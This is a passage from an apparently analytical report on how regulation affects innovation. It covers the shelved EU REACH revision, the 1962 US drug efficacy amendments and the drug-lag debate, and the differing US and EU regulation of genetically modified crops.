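The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version of the revision on 26 September 2025. On 27 April 2026 Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) attributes the decision to growing pressure from political parties and governments, notably Germany's. Corporate Europe Observatory had counted 93 meetings between the Commission and industry and 14 with civil society groups,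 according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026).

Roswall's main argument was that companies needed certainty and predictability, Ranger reported in *EU REACH regulation* (2026). She also called for more competitiveness and less administrative burden. The German chemical industry's association welcomed the decision and said that companies needed less bureaucracy and more trust in innovation. The Commission described the existing law as "fostering innovation". Both were defending a law that German industry had called unworkable in 2003. Companies that have paid to register their chemicals have good reason to prefer REACH to an uncertain new law, so their support now does not prove that the original objections were insincere.

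The Commission can still change the technical annexes without Parliament voting on a new law. It could ask for more data on low-volume chemicals this way, but registration of polymers no longer appears to be under consideration. Polymers remain exempt, 23 years after the Commission took them out of the draft.

The simplification package for chemicals, known as Omnibus VI, has gone much further. It amends the rules on labelling hazardous chemicals, on cosmetics and on fertilisers, and leaves most of REACH unchanged. The Commission presented it as a way to boost competitiveness and expected it to save industry at least €363 million a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law. By ChemSec's estimate, companies spent less than that on registration, an average of about €270 million a year. The savings show that routine paperwork can cost as much as safety data, but not how many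 new products would follow.

Negotiators reached a deal on the package in June 2026, and the Council gave its final approval in November (The Brussels Times, *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety*, 2026). The package postpones revised labelling rules from January 2028 to January 2030 and lets companies provide more product information digitally. It also phases out certain substances in cosmetics that can cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm. The EU planned to publish the law before the end of 2026, with the law taking effect 20 days after publication.

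## The drug lag and the requirement to prove that drugs work

Since 1962, drug makers have had to convince the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States, which is a heavier burden of proof than chemical companies face under REACH. Critics soon blamed this requirement for a steep fall in the number of new drugs, and economists have tried for half a century to work out how much of the fall it caused.

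### From safety to efficacy

*The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* recounts how more than 100 Americans died in 1937 after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial medicine that a Tennessee company had dissolved in a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

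The next reform began as an argument about drug prices. In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the drug industry, believing that patients paid too much and that advertising misled them. A government report had already given critics figures on antibiotics. According to *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019), three manufacturers made 47.4 percent of all antibiotics by 1956, and marketing accounted for between a third and a half of the price.

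Kefauver's bill was close to failing in the summer of 1962, when Americans learned about thalidomide. Pregnant women in Europe, Canada and elsewhere had taken this sedative for morning sickness, and it caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it because the company's evidence of safety was mostly anecdotal. But the company had already given the drug to 1,200 American doctors, as the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* describes, and 17 deformed infants were born in the United States. About 20,000 Americans had taken thalidomide in trials, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

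Congress passed the amendments unanimously that October. They changed the law in four main ways:

- Companies had to prove efficacy with "adequate and well-controlled" studies.
- Before giving a new drug to people, they had to send the FDA their animal results and a plan for the trials. Participants had to give informed consent.
- Companies could no longer start selling a drug because a deadline had passed. The FDA had 180 days to decide, and no sale was legal without its approval.
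- The FDA had to go back and check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked.

Henninger objects in *Drug Lag* that the efficacy requirement did not address the cause of the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the FDA had kept it off the market with its existing powers. The drug would even have passed an efficacy test. According to *The shipwreck of the singular* (Healy, Mangin and Applbaum, 2014), it was the only drug before 1962 to have gone through a placebo-controlled trial before marketing, and the trial found it safe and effective as a sleeping pill. The new control over trials did address a real gap, since companies had been free to test drugs on people without telling the FDA.

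### The industry's warnings

Opponents of the bill relied heavily on the argument that it would hold back innovation. One of them, quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962*, said that if overcautious regulators had blocked penicillin twenty years earlier, "a multitude of lives would have been lost".

Companies reported damage almost as soon as the law took effect. Tobbell, in *Allied Against Reform*, quotes the director of medical research at Lederle Laboratories, who said in early 1963 that the new rules had forced the firm to "close out a lot of projects". He expected companies to show "less inclination to take the long gamble". That July the medical director of Eli Lilly said that the number of outside researchers registered with his company had halved in two years. The law was only nine months old by then, so some of the researchers who left had probably done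 so before it passed.

Academic researchers had similar fears. A committee of the medical schools' association collected 650 replies from 75 schools and concluded that academics would probably do less research on new drugs. Academics had less to gain than the companies from weaker rules, but they were not entirely independent of the industry. In the late 1950s its trade association had helped set up the country's first programmes in clinical pharmacology, the study of how drugs act in people, according to the Science History Institute's *Understanding Pharmaceutical Relations and the Limits of Regulatory Reform*. The American Medical Association, which represented doctors, had a different objection. It thought a patient's own doctor should decide whether a drug worked, and would have thought so even if the rules had not held back any new drugs.

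Kefauver had much less success with prices. He failed to get a requirement that doctors prescribe cheaper generic versions when they existed, and reformers' plans to shorten drug patents also failed. Senator Gaylord Nelson took up generic prescribing in 1967. The trade association responded with pamphlets warning that it would impede "drug research on which future progress depends", and Nelson's bills failed too. The argument was plausible, because companies that expect lower revenue have less reason to pay for research. But Congress never adopted the price controls, so events after 1962 are evidence only about the warnings on efficacy and trials.

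### How the drug lag became a political argument

A drug lag is the extra time a drug takes to reach patients in one country compared with another. In the early 1970s William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the medicines available in the United States and Britain. He found that some important ones had reached American patients more than seven years after British patients, and he blamed the FDA's caution after thalidomide.

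In 1976 Louis Lasagna founded the Center for the Study of Drug Development at Rochester, with Wardell as its first director. Lasagna had run the thalidomide trial, advised Kefauver and helped to create the efficacy requirement. The centre moved to Tufts University in 1984 and is now known as Tufts CSDD. It says the findings on drug lag led to hearings in Congress and were part of the case for reforming the FDA for more than two decades.

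Policy institutes and newspapers spread the argument further. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published work by Lasagna and Wardell. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* said the FDA's requirements had more than doubled development costs and created a large drug lag. Henninger wrote most of the Wall Street Journal's editorials on drug regulation in the 1980s.

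The centre's early money came mainly from unrestricted grants and fees for training programmes, according to Tufts CSDD's *Our History*. Nik-Khah (2014), in *Neoliberal pharmaceutical science and the Chicago School of Economics*, used archives to link the centre's creation to free-market economists at the University of Chicago, who had organised a 1972 conference on drug regulation that Lasagna attended. According to Brody's summary in *A Bit of History* (2014), Rochester's chancellor, Allen Wallis, suggested the centre to Lasagna and personally asked drug companies and pro-business foundations to pay for it. The research also received some public money from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, which supported part of Wardell (1977), *Innovation in Antiepileptic Drug Therapy*.

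It is less clear that money or ideology changed Lasagna's mind. Tobbell's history, as Brody acknowledges, describes a gradual change that was largely complete before Lasagna had much contact with the Chicago economists. Healy and colleagues point to his defence of Panalba, a combination antibiotic that the FDA wanted to ban in 1969. He thought little of the drug and had no stake in it, but he believed that the agency had denied the manufacturer a fair procedure. The centre's funding is a good reason to check its figures against research that drug companies did not pay for.

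### Fewer new drugs, and five explanations

The number of new drugs fell sharply. Economists usually measure this by counting new chemical entities, compounds that nobody has sold as a medicine before.

| Period | New chemical entities in the US | Average yearly sales of each in its first three years | Share of all prescription drug sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | 233 | $1.7 million | 20.0% |
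| 1962–1966 | 93 | $2.7 million | 8.6% |
| 1967–1971 | 76 | $3.2 million | 5.5% |

In 1973 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the amendments had caused the entire fall. He estimated how the number of new drugs had depended on measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions, between 1948 and 1962, and used this relationship to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced after 1962 without the new law. Henninger gives his result as a drop from 43 new drugs a year to 16. According to *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a recent restatement of the case against delay, Peltzman also found no measurable improvement in safety, so he judged that consumers had lost overall.

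Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman had simply assigned the whole unexplained difference to regulation. They listed five possible explanations for the fall:

1. The FDA's stricter rules made drugs more expensive and riskier to develop.
2. The fall was an illusion, because only unimportant or useless drugs had disappeared.
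3. Researchers had already made the easier discoveries in the 1950s.
4. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious.
5. Safety testing had become more sophisticated and expensive, and companies would have adopted the new tests without a law.

Peltzman's model included demand but not the supply of discoveries or the cost of testing. If the last three explanations were partly true, his method would have attributed their effects to the law. Stanley Lebergott made the point about thalidomide to a Senate subcommittee, saying that companies would have tried fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

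The second explanation came from the FDA's head, Alexander Schmidt, who claimed in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had been stable for 22 years. Grabowski and colleagues replied that experts had no agreed list of important drugs and that most academic lists showed a decline. Sales figures also count against Schmidt's claim. If only minor drugs had disappeared, new drugs would have kept most of their share of the market, but that share fell by almost three-quarters.

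Another economist, Martin Baily, had tried in 1972 to separate the effect of regulation from that of running out of easy discoveries. He used the number of drugs introduced in earlier years to measure how many discoveries had been used up. Both factors seemed to raise the cost of a new drug, and regulation alone appeared to have more than tripled it. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of used-up discoveries was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that Baily's measure was unreliable and looked for a better comparison.

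### The comparison with Britain

They chose Britain, which had a strong drug industry, good doctors and access to the same science, and which thalidomide had harmed directly. From 1963 a British committee reviewed the safety of new drugs before sale, but companies did not have to prove efficacy until 1971. If the fall was due to used-up discoveries, fear of another thalidomide or better safety tests, research productivity should have fallen about equally in both countries. A larger fall in the United States would suggest that the amendments had contributed.

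With funding from the National Science Foundation, Grabowski and colleagues measured productivity as the number of new drugs each country discovered and introduced per million dollars of research spending, in 1963 prices. They assumed that a drug came out about five years after the spending.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
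| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If US productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the amendments, the amendments account for the remaining factor of about 2.1.

To estimate the effect more formally, the economists assumed that without the amendments American productivity after 1960 would have fallen at the British rate of 15 percent a year. They then added a variable that was 0 until 1961 and 1 afterwards. Its coefficient in the equation for the logarithm of productivity was −0.85. Since e^0.85 is about 2.3, the amendments had by this estimate multiplied the cost of a new drug by 2.3. When they replaced the variable with the time the FDA took to approve a drug, which had risen from 7 months to 27, they got a factor of 1.86. Across all versions,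 the factor ranged from 1.8 to 2.3.

They tried to err on the low side in estimating the harm done by the American law. British rules also became stricter in the 1960s, and British companies that hoped to sell in America had to meet American requirements. Both would have lowered British productivity and made the American law look less harmful than it was.

Other weaknesses could have made the estimate too high. The British baseline covers only two years. President Kennedy signed the amendments in October 1962, so companies introduced most of that year's drugs under the old rules, yet D counts all of 1962 as regulated. The gap between the countries had also nearly closed by 1970–74, when productivity was down by a factor of 8.0 in the United States and 6.7 in Britain. The economists thought that Britain's own efficacy requirement might explain its late drop, but the figures would look much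 the same if both countries were running out of easy discoveries and Britain was a few years behind.

The study is still good evidence that the amendments made drugs much more expensive to develop and reduced the number introduced. It does not support Peltzman's claim that the amendments caused the whole fall. If companies had spent the same amount on research without the amendments and found 1.8 to 2.3 times as many drugs, they would have introduced about 137 to 175 in 1967–1971, instead of 76. The amendments would then account for roughly 60 to 100 of the 157-drug decline from 1957–1961, and other causes for the rest.

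### What patients lost

The importance of those missing drugs depends on what they would have done for patients. The most dramatic estimates concern individual drugs that arrived late. Wardell calculated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from dangerous sedatives in the five years to 1971, while nitrazepam, a safer sedative, was available in Britain but not in the United States. His figure assumes that American doctors would have switched to nitrazepam.

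Critics also blamed the FDA for holding back beta blockers, heart drugs available in Europe from 1967. Henninger cites an estimate that the drugs save at least ten thousand American lives a year. Multiplying that number by the years of delay exaggerates the loss, because researchers took years to show that beta blockers prevent deaths after a heart attack. They showed it with controlled trials, the kind of evidence the amendments demanded.

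Broader comparisons disagree about the size of the lag. The Tufts centre found that, of 46 drugs the FDA approved in 1985 and 1986, 72 percent had already been on sale abroad, for an average of 5.5 years. Davis and Abraham (2013), in *The Political Economy of 'Innovative' Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era*, call the drug lag a mythology and cite studies that focused on important drugs. In one, Daniels and Wertheimer examined 198 drugs available abroad but not in the United States at the end of 1976, and judged that only 14 percent offered a potential advance in treatment. In another, Schweitzer and colleagues studied 34 drugs from 1970 to 1988 that doctors and pharmacists considered very significant. The FDA ranked third of eight countries in approving them, and it approved more of them before Britain did than after.

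The drug lag was probably real in the 1970s but less serious for important drugs than the total counts suggest, so "mythology" is too strong. Fourteen percent of 198 is about 28 drugs, which could have helped a great many people. If 14 percent of the 60 to 100 missing drugs were also real advances, Americans would have missed about 8 to 14 of them in five years. The government study that found 13 of 14 significant drugs reached Europe first also contradicts Schweitzer's ranking, so the result depends heavily on which drugs researchers choose.

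The FDA did not cause every delay. In 1980 GAO, the congressional auditor, examined 27 applications that had waited more than three years for a decision and concluded that they were incomplete, and the companies agreed. A year earlier, Wardell had cited the auditors' preliminary report in *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* as evidence of bureaucratic holdups and poor communication. Both findings could have been right, since an agency that explains its requirements badly will receive incomplete applications. Some drugs were also missing because companies neglected rare diseases, which had too few patients to make a medicine profitable. In 1983 Congress offered companies tax relief and exclusive sales rights to develop such drugs.

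The strongest pressure for faster approvals came from people with AIDS. In October 1988 a large group demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters, arguing that terminally ill patients were willing to accept risks that the agency normally refused. But Davis and Abraham note that regulators in Britain, Sweden and Germany halved their approval times between the late 1980s and 1996 with hardly any pressure from patients. Companies there had asked for faster decisions, and in Britain and Sweden they paid higher fees in return.

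### What the efficacy rule prevented

The amendments protected patients from drugs that did not work, and the review of older drugs suggests how common these were. About 4,000 products had reached the market since 1938 without proof that they worked. The FDA did nothing about them until 1966, when its new head, James Goddard, asked the National Academy of Sciences for help. Thirty panels with almost 200 academic doctors finished the evaluations in three years. Tobbell reports that the FDA withdrew some 300 drugs as a result, or about 7.5 percent of the total.

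By 1984 the FDA had finished reviewing 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, or 31 percent, not effective. Peltzman had estimated a much lower share of ineffective new drugs, below 10 percent both before and after 1962, using the judgments of hospitals, state assistance programmes and the American Medical Association. The comparison is not exact, because he looked only at new chemical entities, while the FDA's review also covered combinations such as Panalba.

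A finding of "not effective" could also mean that nobody had done a proper trial. Healy and colleagues write that panel members did not know the FDA would disregard their shared opinion that a drug probably worked unless a controlled trial supported it. Some of the drugs that disappeared may therefore have been useful. Even so, companies had sold hundreds of medicines for years without good evidence that they worked.

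Peltzman thought the harm from ineffective and unsafe drugs "trivial compared to gains from innovation". According to Brody, one of the Chicago researchers later argued that weaker regulation would be worth it even if it led to several more thalidomide disasters. Such calculations easily undervalue the trials. A useless drug wastes money and can keep a patient from taking one that works. Doctors cannot easily tell from their own experience which drugs work, because many patients recover anyway. Danzon and Keuffel's survey of drug regulation describes the evaluation of safety and efficacy as a public good that an expert agency can in theory provide efficiently. The FDA goes further in *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone*, crediting the amendments with a "culture of quality and innovation" in which the best treatments succeed instead of the most heavily marketed ones.

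Nobody has measured how much illness the efficacy requirement prevented, so it is uncertain whether that benefit outweighed the loss of new drugs. Peltzman's answer depends on attributing the entire fall in new drugs to the law. If the law caused only half of it, his case would be considerably weaker, though his result might still hold.

### Cheaper ways to protect patients

Britain had a lighter rule in the 1960s. A committee classified each new drug by its therapeutic value and sent its verdict to doctors, and the health service could discourage them from prescribing drugs of "unproven value". Companies could sell a drug without proof that it worked, but they could not easily hide this. This suggests that Congress had a less burdensome option. However, Britain stopped relying on this approach and required proof of efficacy from 1971.

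The best recent evidence that lighter review can increase innovation comes from medical devices. The FDA sorts these into three classes. Most devices in the highest class need premarket approval based on clinical evidence, while a device in the middle class usually only has to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers compared types that were moved with types that were not. After a move, companies produced more and better inventions, new firms entered the market, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell. Rogers found no measurable increase in deaths and serious injuries from defective devices, and for some types they became less common.

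His explanation for the safety result is that premarket approval protects manufacturers from many lawsuits. When a device moves to a lower class, its maker loses that protection and has more reason to prevent injuries. So the choice was partly between control by the regulator before sale and control by the courts afterwards. The FDA also chose which devices to move, and presumably picked types it already understood well, so the results support lighter rules for familiar products much more than for entirely new ones.

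Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, studied two other cases. In one, the government lowered the barriers to making generic drugs in 2017, after which more companies entered the market and prices fell. In Mulligan's model, this deregulation discourages innovation because inventors expect more competition, but patients gain more from cheaper medicines than they lose from reduced innovation.

Mulligan's second case is the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, which he credits with unprecedented net benefits. The manufacturers still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers before the FDA authorised them. The government had also paid for much of the development and bought doses in advance, which it does for few other products. Regulators can therefore save a great deal of time without giving up large trials, at least when the disease is common enough for trials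 to produce results within months.

Ordinary review times may also affect drug development. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, found that drug categories with review times three months longer had on average one fewer drug in development. Long reviews may discourage companies, but diseases that are hard to treat could also lead to both longer reviews and fewer candidates.

### One trial instead of two

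Since the 1980s Congress and the FDA have created several faster routes to approval. More than half of the products the FDA approved between 1980 and 2022 used at least one expedited route or special designation, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Since 1992 more than one in ten new drugs have received approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that researchers hope will predict longer life or better health.

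The FDA has also come to accept fewer studies. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) covers all novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. From 2017, the FDA most often approved a drug on the basis of one study. The share of studies sponsored by companies rose, and on average sponsors took longer than the one-year legal limit to publish their results. The data start in 2016, so they cannot show how much of the change came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a law passed that December to speed up drug development. The number of studies is also a rough measure of evidence, since one large trial can be more convincing than two small ones.

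Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reports that the FDA had adopted a one-trial standard for approval by December 2026. The government was also trying to speed up trials through a plan called Operation Trialblazer. Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, asks whether the plan will be enough for the United States to catch up with China, where a growing share of trials takes place. Critics of the FDA made a similar comparison with Britain in the 1970s.

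Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. Each trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 2.5 percent of the time. If the FDA requires one trial, it approves 90 drugs that work and about 22 that do not, so a fifth of its approvals are false. If it requires two independent trials, it approves 81 drugs that work and probably at most one that does not. The second trial therefore prevents about 22 false approvals, but it also leads the FDA to reject 9 more drugs that work and adds cost and delay.

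Which rule is better depends on the disease. For pancreatic cancer, *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites an analysis that supports accepting a 23.9 to 27.8 percent chance of approving an ineffective drug, about ten times the usual threshold. Patients who will soon die without a new treatment lose little by trying one that fails. *From Signal to Certainty*, a 2026 paper on the lung disease COPD, argues that a single trial can be enough in cancer when a drug has a large, rapid effect and researchers understand how it works. These conditions rarely hold for COPD, where the biology is poorly understood and only an estimated 16 percent of drugs reach the market, the lowest rate among 11 major disease areas.

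## Product or process: genetically modified crops in the United States and the European Union

Drug regulators everywhere agree that a new medicine needs a review, but governments regulating genetically modified (GM) crops have disagreed about which plants need one. In 1986, US officials adopted the principle of product-based regulation, under which a plant needs a review if its properties are new or risky, however the breeder made it. In 1990, European lawmakers wrote into law a process-based approach, under which a plant needs a review if the breeder used a particular method, such as moving genes between species. Biotechnology companies on both sides of the Atlantic argued that strict rules would make their country lose its lead, an argument that succeeded in the United States but mostly failed in Europe.

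### One trait, three methods

Imidazolinones are herbicides that kill plants by blocking an enzyme. A small change in the gene for that enzyme makes a crop tolerant, so that a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Breeders can produce such a plant in at least three ways:

- In mutation breeding, they treat seeds with chemicals or radiation, which causes random mutations, and keep the seedlings that survive the herbicide. The chemical company BASF sells wheat and rice of this kind under the brand name Clearfield.
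- In gene transfer, they insert a tolerant version of the gene from another species. BASF and the Brazilian research agency Embrapa did this with soybeans, using a gene from thale cress.
- In gene editing, they cut the plant's own DNA at a chosen place and change a few letters. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, compare the best-known tool, CRISPR, to molecular scissors.

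The main environmental risk comes from the trait. A herbicide-tolerant crop can pass its tolerance to related weeds, and farmers who spray the same herbicide every year favour any weed that survives it. In the southern United States, Clearfield rice crossed with weedy rice, which then became tolerant. GM laws had not covered Clearfield rice because it came from mutation breeding.

| Method | US Department of Agriculture, rules in force in 2026 | Canada | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 |
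|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation breeding | No review | Review | Exempt from GM rules | Exempt from GM rules |
| Gene transfer | Review if the plant contains DNA from a plant pest | Review | GM authorisation | GM authorisation |
| Gene editing | Usually no review, for lack of plant-pest DNA | Review | GM authorisation | GM authorisation, because the plant tolerates a herbicide |

Canada reviews "plants with novel traits" regardless of how they were produced, so only Canada treats the three plants alike. The American and European rules both depend partly on the production method, though in different ways.

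Process-based regulation still has a reasonable defence. Each method can leave its own unintended changes in the plant, and a regulator who knows only the intended trait may not look for them. But European law exempts random mutation, which probably causes more unintended changes than gene editing does. A list of methods is also easier to enforce than a judgement about which traits are new, and a label based on the method helps shoppers who want to avoid GM food for reasons unrelated to safety.

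### Substantial equivalence

Regulators usually begin their review of a GM food by comparing it with the ordinary version. In 1993 the OECD recommended that if a new food is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, regulators can treat the two the same way. For a herbicide-tolerant soybean, the company measures protein, fats, vitamins and the natural toxins and allergens of soya, and compares the results with the usual range in conventional beans. It then tests whatever is different, which may be a single new protein. Scientists check how fast the protein breaks down in digestion and whether it resembles known allergens, and they feed large doses of it to animals.

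The approach avoids a practical problem with testing whole foods. Toxicologists can give a rat hundreds of times the human dose of a chemical, but they cannot feed it hundreds of times a normal diet of soybeans.

Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer criticised substantial equivalence in the journal *Nature* in 1999. They objected that nobody had defined how much two foods could differ and still count as equivalent, and that the approach gave companies a reason to skip toxicological tests. They also pointed out that Monsanto had analysed soybeans grown without glyphosate, the herbicide that farmers would spray on them. Monsanto's scientists published an analysis of sprayed beans the same year and found no important difference in composition. This answered the objection about spraying, but equivalence remained undefined. Substantial equivalence is a good way to find what to test, but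 it is a poor basis for concluding that a food is safe.

### The American policy of 1986 and 1992

The US government never passed a law on GM crops. *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes how the government's 1986 Coordinated Framework divided their regulation among three agencies under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) checks whether a plant could harm other plants; the EPA regulates pesticides, including those a plant makes itself; and the FDA oversees food and animal feed. Monsanto was among the companies that had asked for federal oversight.

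The USDA's regulation was less product-based than the principle suggested. The department had powers over "plant pests", and from 1987 it used them to regulate GM plants made with material from a plant pest. This covered most GM plants, because engineers usually inserted the new genes using a bacterium that infects plants. In 2011 the department told the lawn-care company Scotts that its herbicide-tolerant bluegrass needed no permit, because Scotts had inserted the genes with a device that fires coated metal particles and had used no plant-pest DNA.

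In May 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat GM foods like any others and hold companies responsible for their safety. A company needs formal approval only if it adds a substance that differs significantly from those already in food. Otherwise it may consult the FDA voluntarily by submitting a summary of its safety data. If the FDA is satisfied, it sends a letter saying it has no further questions, but the letter is not an approval. In practice companies have consulted the FDA about the GM crops they planned to sell as food, partly because grain buyers expect it. In 2001 the FDA proposed making notification compulsory but never finished the rule, and in February 2024 it reaffirmed the voluntary process for gene-edited plants.

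Vice President Dan Quayle presented the policy as a way to promote growth. He chaired the White House Council on Competitiveness, which reviewed regulations that businesses found burdensome. Quayle said that biotechnology, a $4 billion industry in 1991, should reach at least $50 billion by 2000 "as long as we resist the spread of unnecessary regulations". The government largely met that condition, but the industry's revenue in 2000 was roughly half what he had predicted, and most of it came from medicines.

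The FDA's scientists were less united than the announcement implied. In an internal memo that came out in a later lawsuit, FDA official Linda Kahl wrote that genetic engineering and traditional breeding differ and, according to the agency's experts, "lead to different risks". A federal court upheld the policy in 2000, ruling that the agency's leaders could overrule their staff. Quayle's council was supporting one side of an open scientific question, though the dispute does not prove that the policy was unsafe.

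### Europe's directives and the campaign against them

EU lawmakers adopted Directive 90/220 in 1990. It defined a GM organism as one whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination, and it exempted mutation breeding. A company applied for consent to one national authority, which assessed the plant and sent the file to the other governments. If any of them objected, the Commission and a committee of national officials decided. Consent covered the whole EU, but a government that had reason to think an authorised crop was dangerous could provisionally ban it.

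Seven large companies, including Monsanto, Unilever and ICI, formed the Senior Advisory Group on Biotechnology in 1989. They argued that Europe would lose investment to the United States and Japan unless it regulated products under existing laws, and they persuaded many officials. The Commission's 1993 White Paper on growth and competitiveness named biotechnology as a key industry and proposed reviewing the rules. Lawmakers also simplified the procedure for some field trials.

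By then the public no longer trusted official assurances about food. In March 1996, after years of saying that beef was safe, the British government announced that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. Unlabelled GM soybeans from the United States arrived that autumn, and a few months later the Commission authorised a GM maize that most national governments had opposed. In 1999 dioxin was found in Belgian chickens and eggs, and British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own brands. The early crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies, so shoppers had no reason to accept even a small risk. The campaign's argument about jobs and investment addressed neither the public's distrust nor the lack of benefit to shoppers.

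Vogel lists many earlier cases in which the United States was stricter than Europe, so a permanent European preference for caution does not explain the difference. The US required catalytic converters on new cars almost two decades before the EU did, and it restricted aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer while the EU initially refused to act. Vogel dates the reversal to the mid-1980s and links it partly to how Europeans judged their governments' earlier record.

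### The halt in approvals

The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law suspended the approval procedure. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain, and the Commission stopped forcing decisions through.

During the halt, lawmakers replaced the old directive with Directive 2001/18. The new directive cited the precautionary principle, limited each consent to ten years, and required companies to monitor a crop after it went on sale. Two regulations in 2003 added labelling and tracing requirements and gave the scientific assessment to the new European Food Safety Authority. Approvals resumed with a GM sweetcorn, for import only.

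The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, and its panel ruled against the EU in 2006. The panel held that the EU's general halt on approvals, which it dated from June 1999 to August 2003, had caused "undue delay" in handling applications. It also found that six governments had banned crops without an adequate risk assessment. It did not decide whether GM food is safe or whether the EU may require approval before sale. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth, in *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*, an opinion piece against precautionary rules, argue that no scientific evidence supported the halt, but the panel did not base its ruling on that claim.

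### Evidence on safety

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published the most thorough review in 2016. Their committee examined more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. It also compared health data from North America, where people had eaten GM food for about twenty years, with data from western Europe, where people had eaten very little. Rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease, autism and food allergy had followed similar patterns in both regions.

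The committee was careful about how much this proved. National disease rates can reveal only large effects, and Europeans and Americans differ in many other ways. Europeans also eat meat from animals fed on imported GM soya. The committee warned that any new food, GM or not, may have subtle effects that careful study misses. Most of its evidence concerned two traits, herbicide tolerance and insect resistance, so its findings apply less to future crops with altered nutrients. Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six of the twenty committee members had financial conflicts of interest that the report did not disclose.

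European-funded research had similar results. Ludlow and colleagues describe two EU reviews, published in 2001 and 2010, that together covered 131 projects and more than 500 research groups. The reviews concluded that GM technology was no riskier than conventional breeding. Ludlow and colleagues also count 4,485 official risk assessments up to the end of 2019. Companies supply most of the data for such assessments, so despite their number they are less persuasive than the independent research.

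There is strong evidence that the GM foods sold so far have been about as safe as other foods. But nearly all of them went through a review, even in the United States, so we can't infer from their safety record what companies would have sold without reviews, or that the reviews were unnecessary.

Some of the clearest damage from genetically modified crops was economic. In 2006 traces of LibertyLink, an unapproved herbicide-tolerant rice, turned up in American long-grain rice. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, but European and Japanese buyers rejected shipments, and in 2011 Bayer, which owned the variety, agreed to pay farmers $750 million.

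### Yields, pesticides and resistant weeds

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies that compared GM and conventional maize, soybeans and cotton on farms or in field trials. They received funding from the German government and the EU.

| Average effect of GM crops | All | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
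|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +22% | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide | −37% | −42% | No significant change |
| Farmers' profit | +68% | +69% | +64% |

Yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries, where farmers have fewer other ways to control insects. Industry funding made no significant difference to the results.

Critics object that an average over such different crops and places describes none of them well. Many of the studies concern insect-resistant cotton in India. Farmers who adopt new seed early tend to be better farmers, so their skill may explain some of the difference, although several studies corrected for this. Weight is also an imperfect measure of pesticide use, because a kilogram of one pesticide can be far more toxic than a kilogram of another.

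The National Academies' committee found that American national yields had risen no faster after GM crops arrived than before. That finding and the 22 percent average can both be true, because insect-resistant seed prevents losses in places and years with many insects, but its effect can disappear in a national average that conventional breeding was already raising. European maize yields also kept rising without much GM seed. Farmers did benefit from GM crops, but the 22 percent average is a poor estimate of what European farmers lost by growing so little GM seed.

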